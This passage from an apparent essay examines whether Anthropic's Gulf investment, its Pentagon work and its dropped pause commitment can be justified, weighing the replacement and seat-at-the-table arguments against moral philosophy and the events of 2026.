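Anthropic's best defence is that a passive stake transfers very little, especially very little power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it went public, a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public vote, but even then a holder with one or two percent would rarely decide the result.

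But the soft power that Amodei worried about depends little on votes, because a company that hopes to raise $65 billion in May has a good reason not to annoy a large investor in April. MGX also owns parts of OpenAI and xAI, so it could easily put its next few billion dollars into a competitor. Even without a threat from MGX, an executive might cut a paragraph about Emirati surveillance from a speech, and nobody outside the company would know.

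In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The Intercept found that the paper described Chinese censorship and surveillance in detail but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. This is weak evidence of influence, because Washington treats China as a rival and the Emirates as a partner, and a company trying to persuade American officials would probably have focused on China anyway. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic stayed silent about Emirati misuse of AI that it would have condemned in another country.

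Anthropic's finances also affect how dependent it is. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. It had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it will need much more money. But demand for its shares was high. A Bloomberg report cited by Gulf News put orders in the public offering at nearly seven times the number of shares for sale.

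These figures weaken the charge that Anthropic depends on Gulf investors, since a company with that many willing investors could offend one and still raise money. They also weaken Anthropic's claim that it needs Gulf money. Amodei could not have known in July 2025 how easily Anthropic would raise capital a year later, so his judgment may have been reasonable when he made it, but it is much harder to argue that Anthropic needed MGX in November 2026.

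Critics also use Anthropic's own case against authoritarian AI to criticize the company. In 2024 Amodei wrote that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate" and that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that taking Abu Dhabi's money makes such arguments look more like a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy.

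The two positions are consistent if Amodei is concerned about who controls AI rather than who profits from it. A school can take a casino owner's money and still teach its pupils not to gamble, as long as he has no say over the lessons. Parents would still be right to check the lessons, and Amodei's own remark about soft power gives outsiders a reason to check whether investors are influencing Anthropic.

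The distinction between control and profit also gets weaker as AI companies become more important. Anthropic expects AI to transform the world's economy and the balance of power between countries. If Anthropic is right, owning one percent of a leading AI company could become a source of national strength, as owning oil fields was in the last century. A lab that expects this cannot easily dismiss such a stake as a little extra money for a rich government.

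Anthropic could have turned MGX away at its public offering and still raised the same amount. Companies usually have some say over which large investors get shares, and investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling. Refusing would have kept Anthropic from choosing to sell to Abu Dhabi, but MGX could still have increased Abu Dhabi's stake by buying shares on Nasdaq as soon as trading began.

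## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

If MGX could buy Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq anyway, it may seem pointless for Anthropic to turn it away. Defenders of military contracts can likewise argue that refusing the Pentagon is pointless because another company will do the work. This is the replacement argument, and arms exporters used it long before AI companies did. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, recalls that Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters in 2014. The British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States.

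Applied to a lab, the argument has five steps:

1. If the lab declines a contract, someone else will do the same work with the same results.
2. An act that changes no outcome is not wrong because of its outcome.
3. So accepting the contract is not wrong because of its outcome.
4. Nothing else makes accepting it wrong.
5. So accepting it is not wrong.

People rarely state the fourth step, and many would reject it if they did. Christensen borrows a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but it would surely be wrong for the traveller to kill him for jellybeans. Kutz and Gardner would add that an accomplice is still an accomplice even if others would replace her. So the argument works better as an attempt to justify contributing than as a denial of having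 contributed. A lab that wants a justification will usually also claim that accepting the contract or investment makes things better because it is more careful than its rivals.

### A careful supplier and a careless one

Suppose a lab's work for an army would cause 80 units of harm over the life of a contract, and a less careful rival's work would cause 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such units. If the lab declines, the rival takes the contract with probability *r*. Otherwise nobody does the work and it causes no harm. Accepting causes 80 units of harm, and declining leads to an expected 100 × *r*, so accepting lowers the expected harm only if *r* is above 0.8. Accepting prevents an expected 10 units of harm if *r* is 0.9 but adds 10 if *r* is 0.7, even though the lab is the safer supplier.

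This leaves out the effects of accepting beyond the contract itself. A lab's reputation for safety may reassure hesitant officers, so that the army adopts AI sooner and more widely than it would have with the rival. If that adds 15 units of harm, accepting brings 95, and *r* must be above 0.95 for accepting to lower the harm. If it adds 20 or more, accepting cannot lower the harm even if the rival is certain to step in.

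The argument also depends on timing and on how many suppliers the army wants. The rival may need a quarter of the contract period to get started, which would leave it time to cause only 75 units of harm instead of 100. Or the army may want both companies, so that accepting the contract does not displace the rival.

| Assumption | Harm if the lab accepts | Expected harm if it declines, with *r* at 0.9 | When accepting lowers harm |
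|---|---|---|---|
| Rival takes over at once | 80 | 90 | *r* above 0.8 |
| Accepting also speeds adoption | 95 | 90 | *r* above 0.95 |
| Rival starts a quarter of the way through | 80 | 67.5 | Never |
| Army would hire the rival as well | 170 | 90 | Never |

The table covers only harm. A lab that thinks its military work does more good than harm does not need the replacement argument, because it should want the work done no matter who does it.

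A lab that relies on this argument needs to know a lot about its competitors. Christensen lists what an arms exporter would have to find out: what the buyer wants and when, what other sellers can deliver by then and at what price, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. A cheaper offer can do harm even when there are many other sellers, because the buyer can spend the savings on more weapons. Britain sometimes issues export licences with no limit on quantity, and Christensen says a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed to be exported cannot claim to know that the sales make no difference. A lab with an open-ended contract would have much the same difficulty making that claim.

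Christensen also thinks exporters should presume that a sale probably makes a difference, because buyers usually choose a supplier that is better or cheaper than the others. A frontier lab that tells customers its model is the best available can't easily argue that another model would have done as well.

### Small refusals and spirals

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 article, takes the argument more seriously than most of its critics do. He thinks the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, so he can't dismiss a scientist who justifies taking a job developing chemical weapons by saying that someone else would otherwise take it. He replies that the scientist has probably not counted all the consequences.

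The scientist could do something useful instead, whereas the person who would have replaced him may not care whether his own work is useful. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research slightly less respectable among the scientist's colleagues and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, neither of which happens when a rival simply fails to get the job.

Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Refusals can spread in the same way if each one makes the next easier, and so can acceptances. It is hard to predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, but Glover thinks anyone who cares about consequences should consider the possibility. He admits that an obscure scientist's choice may influence nobody, while someone like Bertrand Russell could make a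 great difference by refusing. A leading AI lab is much more like Russell, because its rivals, customers and engineers notice what it does.

The changes in the labs' policies are consistent with a downward spiral. OpenAI and Google have both dropped their earlier bans, though that doesn't show that either was following the other or Anthropic. OpenAI may have moved slightly in the other direction in February 2026. While Anthropic was holding out, Altman told the Pentagon that OpenAI also did not want its technology used for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

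Glover also answers a related excuse, that one supplier among many contributes too little to matter. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's plate. No villager can notice the loss of any one bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a lab that supplies an eighth of an army's AI can't treat its share of the harm as zero.

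Glover does not think that fairness defeats the replacement argument, though a lab that accepts a contract may be taking advantage of a competitor's restraint. People pushing a car uphill can fairly complain if one of them stops, because the others have to push harder, but someone who stays at home on election day doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's article, objects that people who care about fairness think shirking is bad even when it burdens nobody.

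Even by Glover's own test, though, fairness could count against a lab that accepts a customer's terms. Refusing those terms is more like pushing a car than like voting, because when one lab stops refusing, it becomes harder for the others to hold out. If two labs want the same limits on military use and one settles for less, the other loses bargaining power as soon as its competitor signs. This objection doesn't apply if the lab that signed actually obtained the limits both wanted.

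Glover accepts the replacement argument when the side effects are too small to matter, and thinks the scientist may then take the job. He adds that it may sometimes be better not to publicise this conclusion, because people would use it to excuse all sorts of bad behaviour. A company can hardly follow that advice, and once it has defended a contract by saying that a rival would have signed, its rivals can defend theirs in the same way.

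### George and the keener chemist

Other critics object to the idea that only consequences count. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another man who will pursue the research with much more zeal.

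This is a pure case of the careful-supplier argument, since George would do less harm than his replacement and feed his family as well. Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, must say that George should obviously take the job. He disagrees, because "each of us is specially responsible for what he does" in a way that we are not responsible for what others do. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. If he had to drop that commitment whenever someone worse would take the job, other people's plans would decide how he lives. Williams calls this demand an attack on George's integrity.

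Williams doesn't think integrity should always come first. He also imagines Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams supposes that Jim probably should accept. Jim can save people who are standing in front of him and want him to do it, while nobody in George's case is in that position.

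Glover suspects that integrity of this kind is self-regarding, because other people may suffer so that George can avoid taking part. He thinks we could admire a man in Jim's place who could not bring himself to shoot. We would think less of a man who explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and now knew that he should keep his integrity even though nineteen more people would die. This reply is good in Jim's case but less persuasive in George's, where the benefit of accepting the job depends on a guess about how hard another chemist would have worked.

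A company has public commitments rather than a conscience, and some of its staff may have joined because of them. Whether George's case applies to a lab therefore depends on the lab's commitments. Anthropic does not oppose military AI the way George opposes chemical weapons, since Amodei wants democracies to use AI to defend themselves. Most of its Pentagon work therefore did not require it to give up a commitment like George's. Its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons are closer to his objection. If those bans express what the company stands for, a rival's willingness to do the banned work is a poor reason to drop them.

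### An insult that a rival cannot replace

Christensen's main reply to the replacement argument is that a seller causes what he calls an expressed harm even when the buyer would have got the weapons elsewhere. When a company offers weapons to an oppressive government, the people whom that government brutalises can reasonably conclude that the company doesn't care what happens to them, and this insult makes their lives worse.

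The seller need not be callous. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* compares the seller to an employer who turns down an applicant because someone else is better qualified, but behaves in a way that leads the applicant to infer racism. A scrupulous arms company might sell only when it expects the sale to make no difference, but its victims cannot see that intention and have little reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

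A government that buys its tear gas from Britain won't buy the same canisters from America, so one country's sale replaces the other's. But both countries can offer the gas, or invite the police chief to an arms fair, and each offer is a further insult, a sign of disregard. The replacement argument can't excuse the insult in Britain's offer, because nobody else would have made that offer.

Christensen is writing about states that can reasonably be expected to use the weapons for repression or aggression, and people dispute whether the United States is one. But his argument bears on Amodei's offer in March 2026 to keep supplying Claude during the war with Iran. A parent in Minab who read about the offer might well have felt that Anthropic was indifferent to her child's death, whether or not the Pentagon accepted and whatever OpenAI was doing. Even if Amodei had answered that he was trying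 to protect soldiers, she would have had no particular reason to be comforted.

The point applies at least as strongly to Gulf investment. MGX could have made its profits elsewhere, but an Emirati dissident who sees yet another admired company welcome the fund may feel more alone.

Still, an insult is a much smaller harm than a bombing. In the worked example it might add one or two units to the harm of accepting, which would matter only if the other figures were close. Christensen accepts that an expressed harm can be outweighed, and suggests that a seller might even cancel it by giving a large share of the proceeds to the victims. Britain could have donated its tear-gas profits to Hong Kong's democracy movement, though he doubts any government would do this.

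### MacAskill's defence of replaceability

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most sustained defence of this kind of reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He asks what a graduate called Sophie should do if she wants to help others as much as she can. If she becomes a charity doctor and saves ten lives a week, but the next applicant would have saved nine, her choice saves only one more life a week. She might do far more good by earning a high salary and giving most of it away.

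MacAskill extends this to jobs that many people think are wrong, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. Someone else would do that job if Sophie didn't, and would probably emit at least as much carbon. So nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. He also points to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation has to explain why Schindler was admirable.

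MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that George should refuse. But he thinks many graduates have no deep commitment against the careers open to them, and that others have misunderstood their own commitments. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed integrity.

MacAskill himself sets some of the defence's limits. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, although he counts some jobs in the arms industry as merely controversial. The harm must also be a side effect that Sophie doesn't intend. It also matters whether she changes who gets hurt, because a financial trader who replaces another will make different trades and harm different people, some of whom will be worse off because of her. MacAskill thinks her career can still be justified if she reduces the total harm or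 does enough good with her earnings.

An AI model that helps to pick targets is like the trader. It will make different mistakes from a rival model, so even if fewer civilians die with it, some of those who do would have lived if the army had used the other model. It would be false to tell their families that the company's decision to supply the model made no difference to them.

A lab is also harder to replace than Sophie. Hundreds of graduates can do her job about equally well, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A lab could not honestly copy Schindler, who reduced the harm by sabotaging his own product, because the labs have promised to make the military stronger. Glover warns that a scientist who takes a weapons job in order to do it badly will have to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to keep that habit out of the rest of his life.

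MacAskill also worries that Sophie's colleagues will corrupt her, so that she stays in the lucrative job and keeps the money. He suggests that she announce her plans publicly so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. A lab that enters military work to displace a careless rival may similarly come to value the customer for its own sake.

### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

The events of 2026 are the best available test of the first premise, and at first sight they strongly support it. The New York Times reports that Altman began his own talks with the Pentagon a day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, before Anthropic's deadline had passed. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he told OpenAI's staff on Friday 27 February that an agreement was emerging. OpenAI announced it late that night, hours after the government had declared Anthropic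 a supply chain risk (Kahn, 2026). Altman had argued against that label, so he was not simply trying to push a competitor out.

But replacing Claude took months after the announcement. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported at the time that the two sides were understood not to have signed a formal contract yet. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok reached its general AI platform only on 31 August, a step Vincent (2026) describes as long anticipated. The Pentagon had meant to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but stopped using them only around the start of October because Claude was built into so many systems, according to a BBC report relayed in Korean by 정 (2026).

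The replacement took about seven months. In the worked example, a delay that long could make declining the better choice. Here it probably prevented little harm, because the military kept using Claude while it looked for an alternative. A supplier that withdraws after its product has spread through an army's systems does not create the gap it would have created by refusing at the start.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI, the replacement, was more or less careful than Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports OpenAI's claim that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. If that is true, Anthropic was the 100 in the example and OpenAI the 80, and Anthropic's departure reduced the expected harm. Anthropic presumably believes that it was the more careful of the two. Every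 lab has a motive to believe this about itself, and if they all do, they will all accept such contracts and each will cite the others as the reason.

The Pentagon also did not treat the labs as substitutes before the break, since it had hired all four at once. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals began calling small defence start-ups after Anthropic's removal. A customer that wants several suppliers will probably find another if one declines, which makes *r* high. But a lab that accepts a contract from such a customer may add to what the military can do rather than replace another supplier.

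The claim that someone else would do the work anyway is weakest for Anthropic's first deployments, when no other frontier lab was on the classified networks and its competitors were only starting to drop their bans on military use. Someone else would probably have deployed a model there eventually, but perhaps a year or more later, and the military would have had less experience with such models. By February 2026 OpenAI could argue much more plausibly that the work would go ahead without it, perhaps partly because Anthropic had already shown the Pentagon what a language model could do.

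## The argument for keeping a seat at the table

According to the seat-at-the-table argument, taking part is right because it gives the lab influence that reduces harm overall. A lab makes nearly the opposite claim when it defends a contract by saying that a rival would have signed it, since that implies its own participation makes little difference. A company can hold both views if it thinks the work would go ahead without it but would be done worse. It then needs evidence about its own influence as well as about its rivals.

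### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Taking part gives the lab influence that it could not get from outside.
2. The lab will use that influence to reduce harm.
3. The harm it prevents exceeds the harm it contributes to.
4. No cleaner route would work as well.
5. The lab will leave if any of the first four stops being true.
6. So taking part is right.

The fifth premise is necessary because contracts and shareholdings last for years, and an argument that was sound when the lab signed can later become unsound.

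Amodei has come closest to defending all five premises. In October 2026 he replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed nine things that made Anthropic look like any other company in the race. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which one company raises the bar for the whole industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He says the forces behind it are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier", which covers the first two premises. For the third, he says that the sacrifices Anthropic made for safety in the past year "far outweigh" Calvin's list. He had stated the fourth a month earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian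 powers".

The fifth premise is the hardest to find in the labs' statements. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global system for suspending frontier development, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful, like-minded project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Both positions depend on what rivals do, and neither covers a lab that discovers its own influence was too small to justify what it had been doing.

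The argument also mixes two kinds of influence. A military contract might give a lab some say over how soldiers use AI, but Gulf capital gives it none over Abu Dhabi's prisons, and the soft power that Amodei described in his memo is the investors' power over the lab. The money buys the lab a place at the frontier, where it hopes to influence other AI companies and lawmakers. The case for an investment therefore fails if the lab could have stayed at the frontier without it.

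### Influence and the threat to leave

There is some evidence that a frontier lab can influence its rivals. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic was not solely responsible. CA23 (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed" in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, but grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and thinks commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

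Influence over a customer works differently, as the economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who is unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Managers can safely ignore a complaint unless they think the person making it might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most will go at the first disappointment, and nobody will stay to complain.

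A lab has less influence over a defence ministry that can turn to other suppliers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving a lab what it asks for would cause the ministry 4 units of inconvenience, and losing the lab would cause 10. The ministry has a reason to give in only if it thinks the chance that the lab will otherwise leave is above 4 ÷ 10, or 40 percent. If it hires a second supplier, so that losing the first would cause only 5 units, that chance has to be above 80 percent. With a few more suppliers the loss may fall below 4, and then the ministry won't give in even if it is certain the lab will leave. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies covering its classified networks, so each probably has less influence than Anthropic had when it was the only frontier lab on those networks.

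Depending on a customer also weakens a lab's threat to leave, because nobody will believe a lab that can't afford to go. The labs can reply that military work brings in too little money to make them dependent. But a government can punish a supplier in other ways, as Anthropic's blacklisting showed. Anthropic still refused to drop its two bans, which is the best evidence so far that a lab will accept a large loss to keep a limit. It doesn't show how much the refusal influenced the Pentagon.

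Hirschman also noticed how an organisation can make its critics harmless without silencing them. Several members of Lyndon Johnson's administration privately opposed the Vietnam War and kept their jobs. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections they expected and could therefore discount. The dissenters could feel that they had done their duty by objecting. A company that teaches officers to use AI responsibly, as Google does, could end up in the same position if the officers listen politely and then do what they had already planned.

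The fifth premise is most likely to fail when it matters most, because the case for staying can seem to get stronger as the organisation gets worse. A member who thinks he is holding back a disaster will feel that he can't leave now, and he will feel it even more strongly next year.

The same reasoning applies to people inside the labs. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs exercised voice by signing a statement that asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and, according to Fortune (2026), said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Within a week Amodei had published his essay calling for slower progress. Amodei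 says his concerns had been growing for several months, so the resignation may have had little to do with it. But Hirschman would expect managers to listen more closely to the remaining staff once a resignation has shown that people do leave.

### Small steps and lesser evils

A lab that gains influence may no longer want to use it as originally intended. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that used to ban military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. "Boy oh boy has that changed," the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Tegmark campaigns against the labs, but nobody disputes that their policies changed.

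Values can drift like this without anyone being dishonest. An engineer who would refuse to help bomb a city may agree to summarise intelligence reports, then to rank the reports by urgency, and then to rank the places they mention. Each task differs only slightly from the one before, and nobody compares it with the first. Hiring can have the same effect. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former staff who said the company had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

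Hannah Arendt gave the best-known warning about this in a 1964 lecture, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. She was thinking of Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis and said afterwards that they had stayed to prevent something worse. She said the weakness of this argument is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The regime also relied on lesser evils to get people used to evil. It introduced its measures against the Jews one at a time, and people went along with each because they thought refusing would make matters worse, until nothing worse could have happened.

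No AI lab is in the position of a German civil servant in 1938. Anthropic could refuse a government's demands, sue over the punishment and still go public at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. The part of Arendt's warning that still applies is about memory. Amodei wrote about the Gulf money with regret in his 2025 memo. If the company later talks about its Gulf shareholders like any other investors, it will have forgotten that it once saw the investment as a compromise.

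The labs can answer that changing one's mind isn't the same as drifting. Amodei thinks democracies need AI to defend themselves, and a company that comes to believe this has a good reason to drop a blanket ban on military work. One way to tell a change of mind from drift is to ask whether the company's reasons would have persuaded it at the start. A company that has drifted can only explain each step by pointing to the one before it.

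Anthropic does fairly well on this test. It argued openly for working with the military, and it kept two bans when dropping them would have saved it a great deal of money. A company that had stopped noticing its own compromises would be unlikely to do that. Its stated principles are less helpful. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, promised to work "with anyone serious about getting this right", but almost any customer would claim to be serious.

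### Who does the adding up

The third premise requires a lab to weigh the harm it prevents against the harm it contributes to, and the lab has a financial interest in concluding that it prevents more. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. Those figures would have been much lower if its leaders had concluded that the company should not be at the frontier.

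Critics can make their case without accusing anyone of lying. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Someone sure that he means well has less reason to check whether what is good for the world also happens to be good for him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the industry police itself.

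Amodei replies that Anthropic has often acted against its own interests. He cites its strict safeguards against biological weapons, its delayed release of a model called Mythos, its clash with the Pentagon, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its politically risky support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. As he says, a cynic can find an ulterior motive for anything. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, agrees that it gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations forced it to make them.

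How much Anthropic gave up for a choice can show that it was sincere, but it doesn't measure how much harm the choice prevented. Some items on the list clearly do reduce harm, especially the biological safeguards, since Anthropic says it has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. Others show good faith but give little evidence of results. None of those safeguards depended on selling to an army or taking money from Abu Dhabi, unless Anthropic could not have reached the frontier without doing so.

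Outsiders can check some of the labs' claims. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz notes. No outsider can verify a lab's influence on the Pentagon, however, while the contracts and conversations are secret, so the public has to rely on what the companies and the Pentagon say.

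The largest harm to weigh against a careful lab's good influence may be that it speeds up the AI race. Suppose the industry would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without the lab. If the lab's example makes everyone more careful and cuts that risk by a fifth, the chance falls to 8 percent. But another strong competitor may also make everyone hurry. If hurrying raises the remaining risk by 30 percent, the chance rises to 10.4 percent, slightly higher than without the lab. On these invented figures, the lab lowers the risk overall only if hurrying raises the 8 percent by less than a quarter.

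Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a cycle much like Glover's spirals, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month's lead, which would leave little time for the safety research a careful lab might hope to do with it.

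Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a sizable number of companies and countries can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". If the race will happen anyway, one more careful competitor helps. This is the replacement argument applied to a whole industry. It suits a company that is keeping up with the leaders better than one in front, because the leader helps set the pace and can't say it is only matching it. Karpf points out that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning.

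Amodei has at least accepted that the pace is a problem. When he called in September for the industry to slow down, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. That supports the first premise, because a safety researcher without a company would probably not have got an answer from either of them. But this influence came after years of Anthropic helping to speed up the race.

### Cleaner routes

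Amodei defends the fourth premise by comparing building AI with not building it. A lab deciding about a particular contract or investor has other options, such as staying at the frontier while selling only to civilians, or turning down one investor and taking money from another.

After the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, the company raised $65 billion privately and then held the largest public offering ever, so it didn't need military work to stay at the frontier. It may have needed a contract to influence how the Pentagon uses AI, because officers have little reason to take advice from a company whose product they don't use. The claim that Anthropic needed Gulf money to stay at the frontier was plausible in July 2025, but it had become very weak by the time the company went public.

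Outsiders also have some influence. Legislators write laws, and evaluators can report problems that a lab would rather not discuss. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, so he evidently thought he could do more there. It is hard to know if he was right, because an evaluator can study only what a lab agrees to show, and a lab has less reason to co-operate with a critic it can safely ignore.

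Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the labs treat their situation as fixed. Posting as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one could do it more safely than the competition, but he thinks anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances" that make it seem necessary. A lab could point to Amodei's proposals for slowing down and to the statement that many lab employees signed in July. But Soares asks labs to do everything in their power, and a company that spends far more on winning the race than on ending it doesn't meet that standard.

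### The dropped promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included something close to the fifth premise. The company committed to slow or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not show that it had the risks under control. It dropped those unilateral commitments in February 2026.

The change became part of a public attack on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the attempt to build such systems reckless. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*,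 reports that the Center cited the dropped commitments to pause and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Christopher Kutz, who proposed the Complicity Principle, and Jeff McMahan, a leading philosopher of war, also signed. The signatories accuse Anthropic of doing wrong itself, not of complicity in what others do, and their statement doesn't mention armies or Gulf investors.

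The signed statement is still relevant to the seat-at-the-table argument because it rejects the idea that Anthropic can be trusted with power "in the name of the greater good". Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signatories all see how dangerous a company becomes once it equates its own power with everyone's good. The number of signatures shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not whose reasons are right. Verdon, for example, can hardly have the same objections as someone who wants to ban self-improving AI.

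Anthropic answered its critics through a spokesperson, who told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center. That doesn't explain why it stopped promising to pause. Amodei had given a reason in October, when he told Calvin that the company needed the flexibility. He also disputed the picture of its lobbying, saying that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. (Calvin's complaint was partly about a later draft bill that would have overridden much state law. Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled that better.)

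There is a reasonable case for dropping the promise, since less careful companies might overtake Anthropic if it paused alone, and a promise it would never keep is worse than none. But if Anthropic drops the promise, it should also stop relying on the fifth premise, at least to justify its place at the frontier. Without that premise, the argument becomes that taking part is right for as long as the lab thinks so. In September 2026, seven months after the change, Anthropic was still defending its record by citing the policy as one that "sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards", in the words of City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Readers could easily have mistaken that for the promise it had dropped.

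The premise is more plausible when applied to particular customers. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business rather than accept its terms, and a company gives up much less by leaving a customer than by leaving frontier AI development.

### Leon Sullivan's deadline

Leon Sullivan was a Baptist minister in Philadelphia and the first Black director of General Motors. In March 1977 he published a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa, and twelve signed at once. They agreed to end segregation in their workplaces, treat and pay employees equally, train Black workers, promote them to management, and improve their housing, schooling and health care. More than a hundred companies eventually signed, and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded them every year.

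The code improved life for these companies' employees, but American firms employed only around 1 percent of South Africa's workers. The code did little about the government. Elizabeth Schmidt argued in *Decoding Corporate Camouflage* (1980) that it made companies look respectable while they kept supplying an apartheid state with oil, vehicles and computers. In 1984 Sullivan added a duty to oppose the apartheid laws themselves. The next year he said he would tell the companies to leave if the government had not abolished apartheid by the end of May 1987.

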